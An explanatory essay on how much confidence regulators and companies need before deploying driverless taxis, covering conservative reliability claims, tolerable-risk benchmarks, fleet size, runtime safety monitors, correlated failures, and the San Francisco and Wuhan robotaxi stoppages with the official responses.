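*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how the required level of trust changed while British engineers were licensing the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The software that shuts the reactor down was supposed to fail at most once in every 10,000 demands (occasions on which it has to act). The industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the software was backed up by a simpler hardware system, for which a stronger reliability claim could be justified. The regulators accepted the revised figure, and extensive testing later supported it.

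At one stage the reasoning seems to have been that people were fairly confident of one in 10,000, so they could claim one in 1,000 and treat that as certain. Bishop and colleagues worked out when this is justified. Suppose an expert has confidence $1-x$ that the probability of failure per demand is at most $p$, and will say nothing else. If the claim is right, the worst possible value is $p$. If it is wrong, the system might fail every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is therefore at most

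$$x \cdot 1 + (1-x)\,p = x + (1-x)\,p$$

For a claim of one failure in 10,000, this gives:

| Confidence in the claim | Highest chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 1 in 10 |
| 99% | about 1 in 99 |
| 99.9% | about 1 in 909 |
| 99.91% | about 1 in 1,000 |

To support a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 this way, the expert must be about 99.91% sure that the probability is no higher than 1 in 10,000. Claiming an even lower probability hardly helps unless the expert's confidence also rises. An expert who is 99% sure that the system never fails still has to allow for a 1 in 100 chance of failure, all of which comes from the remaining 1% of doubt.

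This is too pessimistic for a system that has already been in use, since somebody would quickly notice a taxi that failed at every crossing. Bishop and colleagues therefore also take into account a record of operation without failures. In their example, an expert starts out 99% sure that the failure probability is at most 1 in 2,000. Before any operation, the bound is about 1 in 95. It improves to about 1 in 1,745 after 50 demands without a failure, and to about 1 in 1,984 after 1,000. It never gets better than 1 in 2,000, because the expert has said nothing about how likely smaller failure probabilities are.

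An expert can get past this limit by assigning some probability to the system having no faults. If that probability is 50%, 1,000 demands without a failure bring the bound to about 1 in 5,300. Bishop and colleagues find such a belief plausible for a simple, formally verified system. The belief is much harder to hold about a learned pedestrian detector, because everyone expects it to miss somebody eventually.

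The calculation also assumes that the demands resemble real use and that somebody notices every failure. If the official thinks there is a 2% chance that summer logs provide no useful evidence about winter, another million summer encounters will not change that 2%.

After engineers fix the fault behind a failure, it is more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume the fix changed nothing than to start counting again from zero. Littlewood and Wright showed this in 1997, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) applies the same kind of worst-case reasoning to driverless vehicles and gives misses and false alarms separate probabilities. The distinction matters because a taxi that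 brakes when nothing is in its way can also cause a crash.

Under a British rule, risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). After Sizewell B, members of a government advisory group suggested adding that people should also be as *confident* as reasonably practicable (ACARP). Nobody had adopted the idea when Bishop and colleagues wrote, and they found that standards generally did not specify how much confidence is enough.

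### The benchmarks and who holds them

The other half of the question is what failure rate, or what standard of driving, the company has to be confident about. At least five benchmarks are in use:

| Benchmark | What it limits | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable risk | The chance per year that a particular person dies | In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) |
| $10^{-9}$ per hour | The rate of one catastrophic failure of an aircraft system | Aviation authorities |
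| Careful and competent human driver | How well the vehicle drives | The UN vehicle forum; in Britain, the transport minister and Parliament |
| Lower average harm | Total deaths and injuries, compared with human driving | In Britain, Parliament, as a second aim of the same law |
| No unreasonable risk | Any risk that society judges unacceptable | The UN forum and national vehicle authorities |

The British criteria for tolerable risk grew out of a public inquiry into nuclear safety. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests that members of the public should not face more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year from a hazard imposed on them for society's benefit. It treats a risk below 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable. Between those figures, the ALARP principle requires the operator to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than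 they are worth.

HSE wrote these criteria for workplaces and industrial plants, but the taxi company could apply them to its own service. If the service killed one person per 100 million miles, and all those killed were passengers, someone who rode 5,000 miles a year would face a 1 in 20,000 chance of death each year. Under the criteria, that risk is tolerable only if the company can show that it has taken every reasonable step to lower it.

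Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the aviation figure, $10^{-9}$ per hour, means nobody expects the failure to occur in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. For example, if 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total, and the expected number of failures is 0.09. Some railway signalling apparently has to reach $10^{-12}$. Bishop and colleagues doubt that anyone can be justifiably confident in numbers like these.

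No practical amount of testing could demonstrate them either, so aviation relies on indirect evidence. The software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical flight software, and none requires measuring a failure rate. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), meeting the objectives gives engineers confidence that faults are rare, from which they infer that failures will be rare too. This inference requires engineers to check the software against a specification, which the taxi company can't do for its pedestrian detector.

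Driving regulators have mostly chosen a human benchmark. Section 2 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), makes the Secretary of State responsible for the principles used to assess self-driving vehicles. Those principles must aim to make the vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads of Great Britain safer than they would be without them (Lewis Silkin, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The government published ten draft principles in June 2026 and invited public comments, which required no technical expertise. According to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, the consultation was to close on 9 September, and Parliament should receive the final statement for approval in 2027.

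Besides the human-driver benchmark, the UN rules require a vehicle to be free from unreasonable risk, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports. Neither requirement sets a numerical threshold. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft avoided any single bright-line measure of performance.

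### Where the benchmarks conflict

A service can meet one benchmark and fail another. Suppose that human drivers in the city injure somebody once in a million miles on average. That average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reading their phones. Careful and competent drivers injure somebody once in 2 million miles, and the taxis do so once in 1.5 million. Replacing average drivers with taxis would reduce injuries, but the taxis would still drive worse than the law demands. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

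Conversely, every taxi can pass the driving test while the fleet makes the streets slightly more dangerous. Suppose the taxis improve until they injure somebody once in 2.5 million miles, which is better than a careful driver. The fleet of fifty drives that far in a year, so it causes about one injury. If it replaces only 500,000 miles of ordinary car journeys, it prevents about half an injury. The rest of its mileage comes from carrying people who would have taken the tram and from driving empty between fares. To detect the added danger, the authority needs to know how passengers would otherwise have travelled, which the company's driving logs do not record.

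Averages also hide who gets hurt. Take an area with 100 road injuries a year, and imagine these figures before and after a large driverless fleet arrives:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 70 | 40 |
| Pedestrians | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

Total harm has fallen by a fifth, but pedestrians, many of whom never ride in a taxi, suffer a third more injuries. Someone who cares only about average harm would approve. Bloomfield and Rushby think a judgement about tolerable risk must consider who bears the risk and who gets the benefit, and on that basis the pedestrians have a strong complaint. Both aims in the British Act concern overall safety, and neither covers how harm may be divided among road users. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, has warned the government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can mask important differences, because human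 performance varies with experience, impairment and conditions.

A fleet with an excellent average safety record can also violate the ban on unreasonable risk. If the company knows that its taxis misread one type of temporary sign, and an update would fix the problem cheaply, it is hard to call the remaining risk reasonable just because the taxis avoid so many other crashes. American recalls work this way. The June 2026 recall of Waymo's robotaxis concerned a specific defect in construction zones, and Waymo could not have avoided it by pointing to its overall safety record.

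Requiring a system to meet several benchmarks at once avoids some of these problems, but it also creates more grounds for refusing the company. An authority that wants to protect people from today's human drivers might reasonably object that a strict standard delays a safer service. How to weigh lives saved on average against harm to people who would not otherwise have been hurt is a political choice. Engineers can estimate both, but they have no special authority to make that choice.

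### The size of the fleet

A rate per mile says nothing about how many people will die until somebody multiplies it by the miles. The American average for all road traffic has recently been a little above one death per 100 million miles. Suppose that driverless taxis have a rate of exactly one, and that each drives 50,000 miles a year:

| Vehicles | Miles per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
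| 10 | 500,000 | 0.005, or one in 200 years |
| 50 | 2.5 million | 0.025, or one in 40 years |
| 4,000 | 200 million | 2 |
| 8,000 | 400 million | 4 |
| 700,000 | 35 billion | 350 |
| 3,000,000 | 150 billion | 1,500 |

The last three rows use real vehicle counts and forecasts. Private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached a combined 8,000 vehicles in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expects between 700,000 and 3 million robotaxis by 2035, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The death figures are illustrative because nobody knows what death rate those vehicles will have.

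The cars in the top and bottom rows are equally good, so a benchmark that compares drivers would treat them the same. But a city that would probably never see a death from ten taxis may think differently about a national service that kills several people every day, even if human drivers would have killed as many. Bloomfield and Rushby argue more generally that minor risks may become intolerable when replicated on a vast scale.

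Fleet size also changes how much doubt an authority can accept. Suppose it is 95% confident in the rate of one death per 100 million miles, but thinks there is a 5% chance that the true rate is ten times worse. At that worse rate, ten taxis would cause 0.05 deaths a year and 4,000 would cause 20. If the authority took six months to discover its mistake, the small fleet would probably have killed nobody and the large one about ten people. The authority could therefore accept weaker evidence for the ten taxis, provided that its permission covers only those ten. A company that wants to grow from 10 to 4,000 would need a stronger case, even if its software had not changed.

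### Deriving the requirement from the operation

Drone regulators have a method for turning a description of an operation into a required level of assurance. It is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. Version 2.5 appeared in 2024. In outline, the operator:

1. describes the flight, including the drone, the route and the people involved;
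2. looks up a ground risk class, which rises with the drone's size and speed and with the number of people living underneath;
3. lowers that class if it can justify measures such as a parachute;
4. finds an air risk class from a to d, according to the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft;
5. combines the two classes in a table to get a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL) from I to VI.

The SAIL determines how thoroughly the operator must meet a list of safety objectives on subjects such as design, maintenance and crew training. Separate requirements cover avoiding other aircraft and keeping the drone out of neighbouring areas.

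Consider a drone up to 3 metres across that flies at no more than 35 metres per second, with a low chance of meeting other aircraft (class b):

| Operation | Ground risk class | SAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Over farmland with fewer than 50 people per km² | 4 | III |
| Over a suburb with up to 5,000 people per km² | 6 | V |
| Over the same suburb, with a parachute that earns a reduction of one class | 5 | IV |

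The operator has to prove far more to fly the same drone over the suburb than over the farm. SORA also grades each safety measure separately for *integrity* (how much safety it provides) and *assurance* (how well the operator has shown this). The lower grade counts, so an excellent parachute gets no more credit than a mediocre one if nobody has properly tested either.

JARUS decided what risk is tolerable when it filled in SORA's tables, so operators don't have to argue about it. This makes decisions quicker and more consistent, but it also puts a political choice in a technical document that most people living under the flight path will never read. The classes depend on the nature of each flight and don't account for how many flights the operator makes, so SORA doesn't solve the problem of fleet size.

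The city could build a similar table for taxis, using speed and the number of pedestrians on each street, though somebody would still have to choose the numbers in the cells. A night service on a ring road might then need less evidence than a daytime service outside a school.

### Dividing the trust among the parts

Once the authority has set a requirement for the service, the company has to divide it among the parts. Suppose a taxi is allowed to fail to give way once in a million encounters, and its pedestrian detector misses somebody once in 1,000. Something else must catch 999 of every 1,000 misses. In the 2021 templates for the British defence laboratory, Bloomfield and colleagues gave examples of claims that might be plausible for sensors of the time, such as that a tracking system identifies 80% of pedestrians who are visible for at least a second. They concluded that learned sensors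 would probably need support from the rest of the design.

The help can come from a safety monitor, provided that engineers can assure the safe region it guards more easily than the learned component itself. The monitor must also detect in time that the taxi is leaving the region, and something must be able to bring it back. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish three kinds, which can work together:

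| Kind | What it watches | In the taxi | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether conditions suit the learned component | A light sensor reports glare that the detector handles badly | Subtle differences from the training data are hard to detect |
| Health | Whether the component is under strain | Software checks whether the detector's answer changes when the image changes slightly | The detector can be consistently wrong |
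| Behaviour | Whether inputs and outputs stay within set bounds | A limit on speed in heavy rain overrides the planner | A wrong output may lie within the bounds |

The environment monitor can be very simple if it only has to detect darkness. For subtler differences, developers can train a neural network to output a confidence score with each answer. This score is not a probability, so engineers have to test which value should trigger a response, and test again whenever the model changes.

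A health monitor can use a method called attribution-based confidence. The software finds the parts of an image that most influenced the answer, makes many copies with small changes to those parts, and counts how often the answer stays the same. If the detector reports "no pedestrian" for the original and "pedestrian" for half the copies, that is a good reason for the taxi to slow down. But if the detector's training data included nobody in a costume, it may report "no pedestrian" for every copy. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore say the method cannot replace an environment monitor.

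The response needs as much care as the detection. A taxi might rely on other sensors, reduce its speed or, if it loses all its sensors, follow an "eyes closed" strategy of slowing down and stopping. A monitor must trigger early enough to provide protection, but not so readily that it makes the service useless. Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the monitors in their example because a learned monitor might be as hard to verify as the component it checks.

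### Why two channels are not independent

The company could instead build a second pedestrian detector and stop the taxi if either one detects someone. Engineers call each detector a channel. If each misses one pedestrian in 1,000, both will miss the same person once in a million encounters only if their misses are independent.

Multiplying is wrong when the same situations are difficult for both. Suppose 10% of situations are hard, because of low sun or a crowded pavement, and each channel fails in 1% of those and never in the others. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 encounters overall, as before. But both fail in

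$$0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.00001$$

or one encounter in 100,000. That is ten times as often as the company claimed, although neither channel affects the other in any way. In general, if $q$ is the chance that a channel fails in a given situation, and both channels have the same $q$, the probability of a double failure is

$$E[q^2] = (E[q])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(q)$$

The first term is the product the company calculated. The variance measures how much difficulty varies between situations, and it is zero only if every situation is equally hard. If the channels have different weaknesses, the covariance of their failure chances replaces the variance, and it can be negative. A camera that failed only in glare and a laser sensor that failed only in heavy rain would never fail together on a dry day. So the company gains more from a second channel with different weaknesses than from one that is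 slightly better.

Two sets of experimental results for conventional software, reviewed by Bloomfield and colleagues, support the warning. In a NASA-funded experiment in the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, had different programmers solve the same missile-detection problem. The other results came from thousands of entries to a programming competition. On average, a second program reduced the probability of failure by a factor of between ten and a hundred. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands would therefore fail together between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. One explanation is that independent programmers make similar mistakes because the same parts of the problem are hard for everybody.

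Applying those factors directly to learned detectors would be unwise because the detectors often share training images, tools and difficult situations. The 2021 templates include a calculation in which five sensors score 0.9 each and a majority vote scores 0.991, but Bloomfield and colleagues point out that this assumes the sensors err independently. Rain might cause different errors in different sensors, which a vote can correct, but an object missing from all the training data may cause the same error in every sensor. A monitor can also share a weakness with the component it checks if both rely on the same camera.

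A system with two channels also needs a way to handle disagreement between them. TIGARS experimented with a modified golf cart that measured distance with both a laser sensor and a stereo camera. Two channels can't produce a majority, so the designers generally trusted the laser and used the camera as a check. This arrangement is still useful, but it depends heavily on the camera being right when the laser is wrong.

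Retraining can weaken such an arrangement without anyone noticing. The TIGARS team trained a neural network to recognise attacks in computer network traffic, then trained it again with twice as much data. Its accuracy on 170,603 test cases rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it got 784 cases wrong that it had previously got right. If a retrained camera channel made new errors like these in cases where the laser also fails, the pair would perform worse even though the camera had become more accurate overall. The team had not studied whether this happens in vehicles, but found no evidence to rule it out.

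Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a simple, well-assured monitor can improve both safety and confidence, because engineers understand how it works. A second complex channel probably improves safety too, but the improvement is hard to quantify, so it adds little to confidence. The same caution applies to a fleet, where fifty taxis running the same software cannot be treated as fifty independent drivers.

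### What the public asks for

Tolerability depends partly on what people will accept. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in China. They showed respondents scenarios with different frequencies of traffic deaths, for either self-driving or human-driven vehicles, and asked whether the risk was acceptable. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be equally acceptable. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite a factor of 100, as a judgement of how much less people tolerate deaths caused by autonomous vehicles.

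Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, surveyed Americans to examine why people demand such a high level of safety from self-driving cars. Part of the reason is that most drivers think they are safer than average, so a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves. If that is right, some of the demand for extra safety comes from people overrating their own driving, and an authority might give that part less weight than an objection to being put at risk by somebody else's vehicle.

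Answers to surveys like these depend heavily on the wording, and a factor of 4 and a factor of 100 came from the same respondents. Few respondents had ridden in a driverless car. Many may become more relaxed with experience, or much less relaxed after a death in their own street. The British government commissioned deliberative research, the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, to help it write its principles. Participants in such research receive information and discuss it before they give a view, which should produce more considered answers than a questionnaire, though usually from fewer people.

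Better surveys would still leave part of the question open. If 80% of a city's residents accept the taxis and most of the other 20% are pedestrians who expect to be hit more often, neither the percentages nor crash records can show whether the majority should be allowed to impose that risk. The company can state in its assurance case which benchmark it used, who chose it, and how many injuries it expects each year in each group of road users at the planned fleet size. The groups expected to suffer more injuries can then raise specific objections before the service opens.

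## How far interdependencies and systemic risk must be counted

Engineers disagree about whether an assurance case for autonomous taxis must count people harmed indirectly, such as a patient whose ambulance is blocked by a row of taxis. A forecast of injuries counts the people the taxis hit but leaves out this patient.

On the narrow view, a taxi that cannot continue has done enough once it stops safely, because it can no longer run anyone over and clearing the street is a matter of traffic management. Car standards have largely followed this view. In 2020, Bloomfield and colleagues found that the international standards dealt with vehicle safety, and that no automotive standard focused on the safety of a whole service. In their example, a car with a critical fault slows down and stops on the shoulder. The vehicle is then safe, but the service still has to find the passengers another ride,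 recover the car quickly and tell everyone affected what has happened.

If one car stops, a tow truck can remove it. On the wide view, an assurance case must also show what happens when hundreds of cars stop at once, because there may then be too few tow trucks, no other rides and nowhere to pull over.

### One cause, many cars

The sensors inside one car can fail together, and so can the cars in a fleet, because the cars run the same software and rely on the same map, mobile networks and control room.

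Illustration 1 uses invented figures. A fleet has 1,000 taxis. Each stops independently about once in 1,000 hours and stays put for an hour, so on average one taxi is stopped at any moment. The chance that 100 or more are stopped at a given moment is less than 1 in $10^{150}$. But if all the taxis also share a fault, such as a map error, that occurs at a rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour and stops every taxi, the whole fleet stops about once in 11 years.

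The shared fault barely shows in the figures a company would normally collect. Each taxi stops 1,000 times in a million hours without it and 1,010 times with it. Running more taxis doesn't help to find it either. In a year of driving around the clock, 1,000 taxis log 8.8 million hours, but the shared fault has had only 8,760 hours to appear, and the chance of seeing it is about 8%. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than $10^{-5}$ per hour, the company would need about 300,000 hours without such a fault, or 34 years. A large mileage can therefore be good evidence about crashes but nearly worthless for fleet-wide stoppages. For those, the company has to rely on its design for evidence. It might, for example, send each map update to 20 taxis a day before the other 980 receive it.

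A fault can also take a whole fleet off the road even if no car stops in traffic. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after its cars had trouble with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company then paused freeway driving throughout the United States. Waymo had allowed freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, so a problem on one Californian highway suspended rides on freeways in Miami. This is the right response if the cars share a fault, but it means that a city can lose a fleet it depends on in an afternoon. The more residents depend on that fleet, the more a safety pause disrupts their travel.

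### A queue that stops the cars

The control room is a shared resource of a different kind, because it can fail while everything in it works.

Illustration 2 uses invented figures. On an ordinary day, each of 800 taxis asks for help once every two hours. A request takes 30 seconds, so one member of staff can answer 120 an hour, and the fleet's 400 requests an hour keep three or four people busy. The company has 20 on shift, far more than it needs on such a day. If the traffic lights fail across the city and each taxi asks for help 12 times an hour, the fleet makes 9,600 requests an hour, which would need 80 staff. The 20 on shift can answer 2,400, so the backlog grows by up to 7,200 requests an hour.

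The backlog can't grow at that rate for long, because a taxi that is waiting for an answer makes no further requests. It levels off when about 600 of the 800 taxis are standing still. The other 200 then make 2,400 requests an hour, which is what the staff can handle. Each taxi alternates between driving for five minutes and waiting for about fifteen. Half the fleet has stopped within six minutes of the lights going out, long before anyone could call in extra staff.

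Doubling the staff to 40 would still leave 400 taxis stopped. If the taxis requested help three times an hour instead of twelve, the original 20 people could keep most of them moving. Letting a taxi clear the junction by itself after waiting a minute for an answer would also help. The company therefore gains more from taxis that need less help than from a moderately larger control room.

Reality is probably worse than the illustration, because stopped cars block each other. Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of a stoppage in San Francisco. Staff then need to free the car at the front first. If they take requests in the order of arrival, they may be helping a car that could not move whatever they told it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith warns that a poor system for sorting requests could create spiralling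 delays, longer than the staff shortage alone would cause. He suspects that companies find this hard to fix when they treat each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

The stoppage Smith was writing about began when a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a person a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the outage caused a spike in these requests. The resulting backlog delayed the answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller, and says that they worked in smaller outages.

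Videos showed some cars stopping in the middle of junctions, where other drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025). City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Many cars must have stopped more than once, since Waymo had only a little over 800 in the Bay Area (Jacobs, *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*), so accounts of more than 1,500 stalled *cars* can hardly be right. There was about one long stop for every four or five of the 7,000 successful crossings, which makes that total less impressive.

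The most serious complaints came from the emergency services. The city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing in March 2026, and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, summarised what came out:

- One robotaxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.
- Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut.
- People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and first responders dealt with at least two of these.

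The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that one of her cars was blocking a fire engine. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended the service at 6 p.m., but that Lurie seems not to have known until she replied at 8:24.

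The fire department had already logged about 50 written reports of interference by driverless cars in 2023, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). The difference in December was that the same event both left many cars in the way and overloaded the hotline that dispatchers use in such cases.

At the hearing, Waymo apologised and took responsibility for its communication failures. It had updated its cars to cross dark junctions more readily, trained its hotline staff and set up a way to handle the most urgent problems first. Its representatives would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity. According to SFCTA, they also declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars in operation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company employed 70 remote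 operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or about one for every 43 cars. That is close to the ratio in Illustration 2, but a supervisor repeating the calculation would also need to know how many of the 70 were on shift and how often the cars had requested help.

### Wuhan and the Fourth of July

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis operated by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. Separate faults could not plausibly have stopped so many cars at once, for the reason given in Illustration 1. An assurance case for such a fleet would have to identify what the cars all depend on and show what happens to traffic when that fails.

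San Francisco had its second stoppage on 4 July 2026, after a fireworks display drew more than 100,000 people to the waterfront. The lights were working this time, but the cars could not get out of the traffic, and some waited until their batteries ran flat. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports dozens of stranded cars, while SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports around a dozen. The cars blocked traffic lanes and trapped the shuttle buses that were taking people home. Tow trucks got stuck in the same jam, and some removals took three or four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*.

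Waymo had prepared for the evening by reducing its service near the waterfront and sending a representative to the city's emergency centre, Lautier notes in *Des robotaxis Waymo à court de batterie bloquent San Francisco*. It later pointed out that its cars had coped with other big events, including World Cup matches. But those events evidently did not test whether cars could leave a crowd when the exits were blocked, or how long they could sit in a jam before losing power.

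A taxi that has stopped harmlessly becomes a lasting obstacle if its battery runs flat. If it draws 3 kW while standing still (an invented figure), it uses 12 kWh in a four-hour jam. The company can easily write a claim to cover this, such as that no taxi enters the area around a large event with less than 20 kWh in its battery. But people analysing the hazards of a moving car have no particular reason to think of it.

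### What officials asked for

After the December blackout, California's DMV and its Public Utilities Commission, which license robotaxis, said they were looking into the matter. Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, told Cyprus Mail that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not now demand proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, wanted the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Both thought companies should need additional permits once their fleets passed a certain size.

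AB 1777, a 2024 state law, requires operators from 1 July 2026 to run a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The longest wait in December was more than a hundred times that limit. The law directly addresses the dispatchers' complaint, but it would have done little for the tow trucks on 4 July, three days after it took effect.

Lurie, who had championed Waymo's expansion, wrote to the state's transportation secretary in July with the summary "Prove it before you deploy it." He asked the state to make companies:

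1. clear disabled cars out of traffic lanes quickly;
2. change routes and service areas in real time during an emergency;
3. share live data about their cars with the city;
4. show through testing that their fleets can handle surges in traffic and demand.

All four concern the fleet, so showing that each car stops safely would meet none of them. Federal officials were more concerned with how individual cars behave around emergencies. News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026) reports that on 8 July the road safety agency NHTSA wrote to the main developers about cars that had driven into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances, and planned meetings to hear their solutions. Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) describes the federal standards that Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed later that month to keep robotaxis out of first responders' way.

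Despite the stoppages, the Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo in August to expand in the Bay Area and Los Angeles and to enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

A blunter remedy is to limit the number of cars. Hector Castellanos, who drives for Uber and Lyft, suggested that self-driving cars should make up at most 5% of California's rideshare vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). He has an obvious interest in a cap, but it would limit the harm from shared faults nobody has thought of. However, even a few cars can cause trouble in the wrong place, as a dozen did on 4 July.

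### Finding the requirements in advance

Waymo learned from a blackout that it needs a plan for dark traffic signals. Companies that have not had such an incident need another way to discover requirements like this, and Bloomfield and colleagues recommend two methods that start from the service instead of the car.

STPA, the hazard analysis that Leveson advocates, treats accidents as a problem of control. The engineers list the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls whom, and go through every command in the diagram. For each one, they ask how it could cause harm in four ways. Applied to the instructions that the taxi company's control room sends out, the method might give:

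| How the instruction could cause harm | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when a taxi needs it | A taxi in a junction waits behind 500 other requests | After 60 seconds without an answer, the taxi clears the junction by itself if the way is free |
| Somebody gives it when it is dangerous | An operator tells a taxi to cross while a fire engine approaches out of view | The taxi checks for sirens and may refuse |
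| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | An operator frees the third taxi in a row before the first | The screen shows which taxis are blocking others |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | An order to avoid a street expires while the fire is still burning | Only the fire service can end the order |

FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, describes a service as a set of functions that people and machines carry out. Each function has inputs and outputs, and may also have preconditions, resources and controls. The output of one function can be the input or precondition of another, so engineers can trace how ordinary variation in one spreads to the rest. In the taxi service, "answer a request" uses staff as a resource and produces a permission, which can be a precondition for "cross a dark junction". The fire brigade's function, "reach the fire", has a clear street as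 its precondition. A diagram of these three functions connects the number of people in the control room to the time a fire engine takes to arrive, which a drawing of the car's components would not show.

Bloomfield and colleagues tried the approach on an imaginary parcel service. A sender loads a package into a driverless vehicle and requests the delivery by smartphone. An operator accepts the request and sends the vehicle off, and the receiver unloads the package at the other end. If the vehicle stops on the way, the operator restarts its control system, and if that fails, arranges another vehicle. The team wrote this down as eight short specifications, and then:

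1. drew the service as a FRAM diagram, with a colour for whoever owned each function, and noticed while drawing it that several important functions were missing;
2. took the outcomes that IEC 62853, a standard on the dependability of changing systems, demands of a response to failure, and reworded them as requirements for the parcel service;
3. checked whether the specifications met each requirement;
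4. changed the specifications or the requirements where they did not, and checked again.

In the end they added more than 20 specifications. They presented the resulting argument in GSN and coloured each goal by whether the specifications met it fully, partly, only with the help of the vehicle's own safety standards, or not at all. An authority could learn a lot from such a diagram because it shows the unfinished parts of the argument as clearly as the finished ones.

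The study is encouraging but weak evidence for the method, because the service was fictional, the team judged its own work, and nobody compared the result with what an ordinary review would have found. Bloomfield and colleagues say the trial confirmed that STPA and FRAM together suit hazards that arise from relationships between components. Yet they did only a preliminary hazard analysis of the service, based on brainstorming, so some goals remained unmet. Their starting specifications also describe a single stopped vehicle. Arranging another vehicle works if one van has a fault, but not if the whole fleet has the same fault. To find such problems, the engineers would have to ask, for each function, what happens when 100 vehicles need it at once.

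### Within and beyond the design basis

No analysis will find everything, so Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two types of resilience. Resilience *within* the design basis, the set of threats and events that the engineers designed for, involves familiar engineering such as tolerating faults and staying available. Resilience *beyond* the design basis concerns threats that the engineers knew of but ignored or did not consider credible, and threats that nobody knew of. Bloomfield and colleagues think the first type is often achievable and the second is much harder.

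A company chooses its own design basis, and can be tempted to exclude awkward events. The December blackout shows that a company can also draw the boundary in the wrong place in good faith. Waymo had designed for a dark traffic signal, and its procedure had worked in small outages. In effect, its design basis covered any one of the 7,000 signals going dark, but not all of them going dark on the same afternoon.

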